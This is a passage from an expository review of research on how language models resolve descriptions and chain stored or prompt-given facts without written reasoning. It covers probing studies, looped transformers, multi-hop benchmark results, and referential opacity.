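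The researchers argue that this is why the model fails in the bottom two rows of the table. When the model learns "Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula" as a single fact, the lower layers retrieve Lula by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Stevie Wonder and have to retrieve his mother. They learn to do this for facts that appear as the second step of a training example, but they get no such training on facts that were set aside.

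Attention-blocking experiments support this account. Preventing the relation's token from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 did little harm on single facts, but preventing the second relation's token from attending to the first relation's token in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, presenting each entity and relation as a hidden state, the model improved substantially on the questions it had been failing.

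So a model can resolve a description correctly and still fail because it learned the next fact during training in a form that works only with a name. This fits Biran and colleagues' account of late resolution.

The result in the table's second row also helps to explain why Karmim and colleagues found almost no success with people who appeared only in single facts. In the August study, a fact set aside usually pointed to an entity that other facts had already introduced in two-hop examples. Karmim and colleagues' held-out people had no such connection. In GPT-2-like models, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) likewise found that success on new combinations seems to require some link between the facts used in two-hop training and those outside it, and suggests that a shared format can provide one. (The reversal curse is a separate obstacle, since there the model fails to get from the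 anchor to the entity at all.)

### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

A description can contain another description, as in "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer". *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao and colleagues (2025), tested how much training models need to resolve such descriptions. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people, with 20 relations for each person, and on questions that joined two, three or four facts. The test questions were new combinations of facts from the profiles.

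| Facts in the chain | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

Of the amounts tried, these are the smallest that gave at least 80% accuracy. With half as many questions, the models scored below 7% on chains of three and four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This pattern rests on only three lengths, and the two-hop model might have managed with fewer than 20,000 questions, the smallest number they tried. As the chains get longer, the models need to see a smaller share of the possible questions, so they are generalising more from each example.

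The main difficulty seems to be the number of possible sequences of relations, rather than the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-fact chain, 20,000 questions were enough. With 20 possible relations in every position, each person has 160,000 possible sequences, and the models apparently need examples of many of them. Teaching short chains before long ones reduced the number of questions needed for four-fact chains from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less.

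To see how the model solves a four-fact question, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to identify each person in the chain from a hidden state. The probes could identify all four people only from the state at the last token before the answer. The researchers then replaced that state with one from a question that differed in just one person. Changing the first described person had the most effect in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. The model therefore resolves each description before the one that contains it. It does this at the end of the question, whereas Biran and colleagues' pretrained models resolve a description at the end of that description. The training questions all had the same form and always asked for an answer at that last token, so resolving a description earlier would have brought little benefit.

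If each lookup needs its own layers, longer chains should need deeper models. Yao and colleagues tested this in a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, using amounts of data that had been enough for a 12-layer model.

| Layers in the model | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for a chain of k facts:

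L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per number, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, so the tokens from the name onwards have to receive everything they need about the relations through attention. The number of different functions that k relations can express grows exponentially with k, so the information to be transferred grows in proportion to k. Each layer can transfer only a limited amount.

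The proof assumes that the model attends to the same places whichever person the question names, and it holds only for some sets of relations. It shows that depth must eventually grow linearly with the length of the chain if everything else stays fixed. For a model like GPT-2 small, with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound wouldn't require a second layer until the chain had more than a million facts. The evidence for chains of two to four facts comes from the accuracies in the table.

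### Models that reuse their layers

*Looped transformers*, such as the Ouro models that Mu and Wang examined, run the same layers several times, so they could look up facts stored in early layers on a later pass. The August study tested this idea by making layers 5 to 8 share their weights with layers 1 to 4. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 97% when only the second fact had been set aside, and to 84% when both had. On sentences based on Wikidata, it was 79% and 66%. With shared weights, the description's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the name's state after layer 1.

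Reusing layers isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen's plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second group correctly. It was trained on two two-hop sentences for each fact in the first group (four in a further test), whereas the August study used about seven examples per fact. A model may need many two-hop examples before it learns to represent the described entity in a form its early layers can use.

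Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, looked more closely at timing. They trained models with 11 layers, which run four or eight times, on invented biographies. After each pass they trained a small decoder to read a fact, such as a person's birth city, from the hidden state, and measured

readable bits = log₂ K − prediction loss in bits,

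where K is the number of possible values. With 200 cities, complete knowledge is worth 7.64 bits, and a decoder that does no better than guessing scores zero.

Facts became readable gradually, and this took more passes when the model had more to remember. In the models with eight passes, the average score reached 95% of its final value after 3.9 passes with 20,000 people, 5.5 with 50,000 and 6.7 with 100,000. The final scores were almost the same, so a test of what the models know would not have revealed this difference. But the model with the most to remember would have had few passes left to use a fact after retrieving it.

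The delay depended on the training objective. When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to give the answer after every pass, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first pass. Storing many facts therefore does not make late retrieval unavoidable, at least in these small models. An ordinary objective scores only the final output, so it does not reward the model for retrieving a fact sooner than it has to.

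A model may be unable to use a readable fact as the input to another lookup, so Massoli and colleagues also studied chains of up to 13 facts in existing looped models with a four-layer block. The entities became readable in the order of the chain. In one model, earlier entities remained readable after later ones appeared, so a single set of states can hold both an anchor and the entity it leads to.

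For the causal test, the researchers took chains of ten facts and changed the current entity at a single token, replacing only the part of the state that their probes used to tell entities apart. When they made the change in passes 2 to 5, the final answer switched to the one the new entity implied in 79% to 97% of cases. Changing a random part of the same size switched the answer far less often. When they inserted the same entity from a chain that had reached it through different relations, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time.

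This means the descriptions were almost completely interchangeable, even with several lookups still to come. But the chains contain only artificial symbols, and, as in the August study, both states come from descriptions, not names.

### What current models can do without written reasoning

Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that the described entity became easier to read from models' internal activations as the models grew. Newer models are also much better at answering multi-hop questions. In tests from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

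In most of these questions, the described entity is a number. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Few texts connect rubidium with a novelist, and always choosing the most common answer would score below 5%. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model worked out the number and used it. None of the questions use phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model could have learned as a fixed name for Andrew Johnson.

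A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the atomic number, may not know the prizewinner, or may have found the number too late. When the questions used better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. Even a correct answer doesn't show where the model resolved the description or whether the resulting state resembles the one for the number itself. Gemini 3 Pro's results are also less certain, because its reasoning can't be switched off and the workaround may have let some hidden reasoning through.

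The scores also depend on the prompt. The prompts for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 included a count from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop ones. The count contains no relevant information and adds no layers, but it gives the model more tokens at which to compute. A low score without such extra tokens may therefore not be the limit of what the model can resolve.

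*ImplicitHop* (2026) removes one of these uncertainties by using only facts that the models had learned. With reasoning switched off, three large open models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops, so short chains were evidently not too hard in themselves. The results probably differed because attention can find a fact in the prompt from any layer, while a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it. The format also matters, since the same models found a point two steps away in an artificial network only 9% to 40% of the time.

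Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 come closer to comparing descriptions with names. The question began with Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and identify the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with increasingly indirect descriptions.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
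|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall to 20% almost certainly isn't. Astra could surely name Einstein's birthplace if asked directly, but replacing "Ulm" with a description made it much less likely to reach the answer. The scores don't show whether it failed to identify Ulm or identified it too late to complete the remaining steps.

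Astra's advantage extends to other kinds of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning) reports results on 37 sets of tasks to be done without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

Astra has a looped architecture, which would give it more than one chance to use facts stored in its early layers. However, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that Astra's hidden serial depth (the total number of steps in sequence) is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. If so, the improvement could come from reusing layers, better training or both.

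## When the surrounding text decides what a description means

To resolve "the author of *Hamlet*", a model needs a fact it learned in training. But "the tall person in the list" can refer to Alice in one prompt and Bob in the next, so the model has to use attention to find the person in the prompt. This works only if the model has stored the person's height at an earlier token in a form that attention can retrieve.

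### Finding the tall person in a list

In *Slot Machines* (April 2026), Bogdan and Lindsey studied how models store this kind of information. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the model's state in layer 45 of 64 at the end of every sentence.

An ordinary probe looks for a trait in one fixed direction. But the model might represent Alice's patience in one way while it reads about Alice and in another while it reads about Bob, who comes next. To allow for this, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a *multi-slot probe*, which contains several classifiers, or slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets:

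P(trait of character e) = softmax(Σₖ α(e, k, t) · Wₖ h(t)).

Here h(t) is the state at token t, Wₖ turns it into a score for each trait, and α(e, k, t) is the weight that character e's router gives to slot k. The researchers did not assign the slots any roles in advance.

With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of the traits, averaged over all the characters described up to each point. With two slots it identified 47.0%, and with four it identified 56.3%. Guessing would give about 7%. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. If Alice was described just before Bob, the probe could recover both their traits from a single state while the model processed Bob's description. Accuracy was much lower for characters further back, except the first in the list. The current-character and previous-character slots read largely different directions,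 with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights.

To test whether the model uses both kinds of information, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." The model had to complete "The tall character is named". They patched in states from a second list, in which Alice and Carol had exchanged traits. Patching the states at the words about Alice and Carol moved the answer towards Carol. Patching those at the words about Bob, who follows Alice, and David, who follows Carol, had no effect, although these states also carry information about the previous character's height.

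The model might still have used the information on Bob's words if Alice's had not already provided an answer. Another test makes that less likely. The model read a list with no tall character and had to say whether there was one. The researchers patched Bob's words with states from a list in which Alice was tall, so only Bob's words carried any trace of a tall character. The model's answer hardly changed.

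The reason seems to be that attention heads find the tall character by attending to tokens where the direction for "the current character is tall" is active. On Bob's tokens, Alice's height is represented in a different direction, so the heads don't pick it up. This is probably useful, because if both directions were the same, heads looking for the tall character would attend to Bob's tokens as well as Alice's.

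The model does use the previous-character information when a description depends on order. When asked who came after Alice, it finds words that carry the information "the previous character is Alice", and patching that information changed the answer to a different name. So the model uses different parts of its states to find "the tall character" and "the character after Alice", even when both are in the same list.

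Some sentences require the model to keep two complete facts at a single word. After "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", models had to say what Bob prepares. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. A model could score 75% by keeping one of the two facts at each word and guessing the other, so that score doesn't prove success. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the difficulty lies in separating the two facts at "food". Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine the internals of the models that succeeded. Those models may store both facts at "food", or they may move one of them to the full stop.

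### Following relations through the prompt

Resolving "the tall character" takes one lookup. Resolving "the friend of the parent of Amber" takes two, like the first part of a three-hop question. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, gave five models a list of relationships among six people and asked them to interpret phrases of this kind. One task was to name the person. The other was to write the phrase as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), which doesn't require knowing who the person is.

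The models named the right person 79.8% of the time and wrote the right formula 95.0% of the time. Human participants, who saw only the shortest phrases, did better at naming the person (83%) than at writing the formula (71%). Most of the models' gap comes from the half of the questions that replaced names and relations with arbitrary letters. The reported averages imply that with ordinary words the models scored about 93% on naming the person and about 97% on writing the formula. Evelo and colleagues suggest instead that models are weaker at reference because they learn from text alone. The models could write out their steps, so the scores show little about what they can resolve internally.

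*ImplicitHop*, from October 2026, rules out written steps and compares the two sources of facts directly. Its questions join up to six Wikidata facts, using relations that have a single value, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. There are three conditions:

- **Facts in the prompt.** Every entity has an invented name, so memory can't help. The prompt also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model can't just pick the only birth year it sees.
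- **Facts in memory.** The prompt contains only the question. The test includes only chains whose individual facts the model can state.
- **Both.** The prompt gives the facts under their real names, again among decoys.

On questions that needed two facts, the three main models scored only 37% to 64% from memory, but all scored 100% when the facts were in the prompt. So they can resolve a description and use the result without writing anything down, and the gap fits the account of late resolution.

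The two conditions differ in other ways too. A prompt with 17 chains gives the model many more tokens at which to compute, which can raise scores by itself. The model could also combine facts while it reads them. If it has read that A is married to B and then reads that B was born in C, it could record C as the birthplace of A's spouse. The question would then require only one lookup. *ImplicitHop* measures answers, so its results can't show whether this happens.

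With six facts, the models scored 4% to 29% from the prompt alone, 2% to 6% from memory alone, and 36% to 71% with both. Memory may supply a link that attention missed, or familiar names may be easier to keep apart than invented ones.

The benchmark's artificial networks were harder than the Wikidata chains, even though the prompt listed every connection in the network. The chains require only one value at each step. In the networks, each point has about three neighbours, so to name a point exactly two steps away, the model has to follow several routes and exclude any point it can also reach in one step.

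### When a name cannot replace the description

In all of these tests, the model can safely treat a description as another way of referring to the same person, but this doesn't work for every sentence. Suppose a woman wants to meet her neighbour Yuri Gagarin, but she believes that the Earth is flat and has no idea that he has been to space. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is true, but "She wants to meet the first person in space" seems false, because she would deny wanting that. If "wants to meet" were replaced with "met", the two sentences would have to be both true or both false.

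Philosophers call a context *referentially opaque* if exchanging two expressions for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Verbs such as "wants", "believes" and "hopes" create such contexts. For example, "The woman wants to meet the first person in space" has two readings. On the *de dicto* reading, she must think of Gagarin as the first person in space. On the *de re* reading, the speaker uses the description only to pick out Gagarin, whatever she knows about him. *Puzzles of Existential Generalisation from Type-theoretic Perspective* (2022) explains that only the *de dicto* reading blocks the exchange. The linguists Zhang and Davidson report that people accept both readings when the context supports them.

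Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether language models represent this difference. They used GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, the largest models in two families that are now very old. They used Gagarin as an illustration, but their test sentences were mostly about languages, religions and capitals. They labelled "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" as equivalent, and pairs with verbs such as "wants" or "hopes" as non-equivalent. They kept only facts that the model could complete correctly, to ensure it had at least learned to connect the name with the description.

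A probe received one vector for each sentence in a pair and classified the pair as equivalent or not. It scored 100% for both models, but it could do so just by detecting verbs like "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined two clauses in every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every sentence then contained both a verb like "speaks" and a verb like "wants", and the correct label depended on which clause had the name in one sentence and the description in the other.

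| | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Single clauses | 100% | 100% |
| Two clauses, equivalent pairs | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Two clauses, non-equivalent pairs | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Two clauses, all pairs | 50.4% | 51.0% |

The overall scores for two clauses were at chance level. The models' vectors for equivalent pairs were also no more alike than those for non-equivalent pairs. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task, 10,000 examples made no difference, but with enough examples the probe's accuracy approached 100%. They caution that the models may have learned some other shortcut.

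A model could fail this test and still handle the sentences correctly. The probe used only one vector per sentence, and the model may store the details of each clause at that clause's own words. The labels also assume the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, swapping the name and the description makes no difference, even after "wants". Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would often call such pairs equivalent.

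*Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) tested newer models, including GPT-4, on the same two readings, but with dates instead of verbs such as "wants". For example, a statement made in 2023 that the pope was a native speaker of German in 2010 could be about Francis, the pope in 2023, or Benedict XVI, the pope in 2010. Only Benedict fits, because a person's native language doesn't change. The prompts supplied all the necessary facts, and the model had to choose between the two interpretations.

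When GPT-4 answered immediately, it was right in every case where the description meant the holder at the stated date, but in only 20% of cases where it meant the current holder. With written reasoning, it scored 99% and 67% respectively. It often rejected the current holder because she had not yet held the office at that date, although the *de re* reading doesn't require her to have held it then. These results don't show how current models treat the sentences about Gagarin, because GPT-4 is an old model and dates may be easier or harder than beliefs and wishes.

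### When the referent changes with time

A model that always resolved "the pope" to Francis would give Buenos Aires, rather than a town in Germany, as the birthplace of the pope in 2010. It would also fail on sentences about the office, such as "The pope is elected by the cardinals", which is true whoever the pope is. The model therefore has to keep the description available as well as the person it refers to.

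If a date comes before the description, the model can use it to work out which entity the description refers to. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a date affects recall in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their sentences name the person, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, but changing the date to 2020 makes it Juventus.

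The researchers patched the state at the end of the name from the sentence with one year into the sentence with the other. This made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's less likely, and hardly affected the answers for other years. The change was mostly specific to the person, since applying a general year effect estimated from other people's names reproduced at most about a quarter of it.

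The models also used a second route, in which information about the year passes directly to the last token and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and the models use both for most questions. The route through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about which office somebody held, compared with 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that specialise in facts tied to a date. Disabling these heads damaged recall of those facts but not of facts that stay the same.

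These experiments contain no descriptions, but they affect how researchers should compare descriptions with names. Even the state for "Cristiano Ronaldo" depends on the year in the sentence, so a fair comparison has to put the name and the description after the same text. Word order also matters, because the state at "pope" can already favour Benedict in "In 2010, the pope", but in "the pope in 2010" the date comes too late to affect that state.

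Often the text gives no date, and "the president" means whoever holds the office now. The model then needs some notion of the current year, and it may have more than one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this notion in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, and they inferred it from verb tense, by finding the first year for which a model prefers "is" or "will" to "was" after "In [year] there".

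They then told a small model, which they had trained to read the year from its instructions, that the current year was some other year between 1900 and 2250. It repeated the new year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years they tried, but its use of tense matched the new year for only 1.7%. In larger models from other families, tense followed the instruction more often, but for at most 53.3% of the years.

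A model that says it is 2005 may therefore still take "the president" to mean whoever held the office when its training text ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this with offices. When they tried to infer a model's current year from the facts it recalled, they got no clear answer. A test could change the stated year and ask where the president was born, using only presidents whose birthplaces the model can give when told their names.
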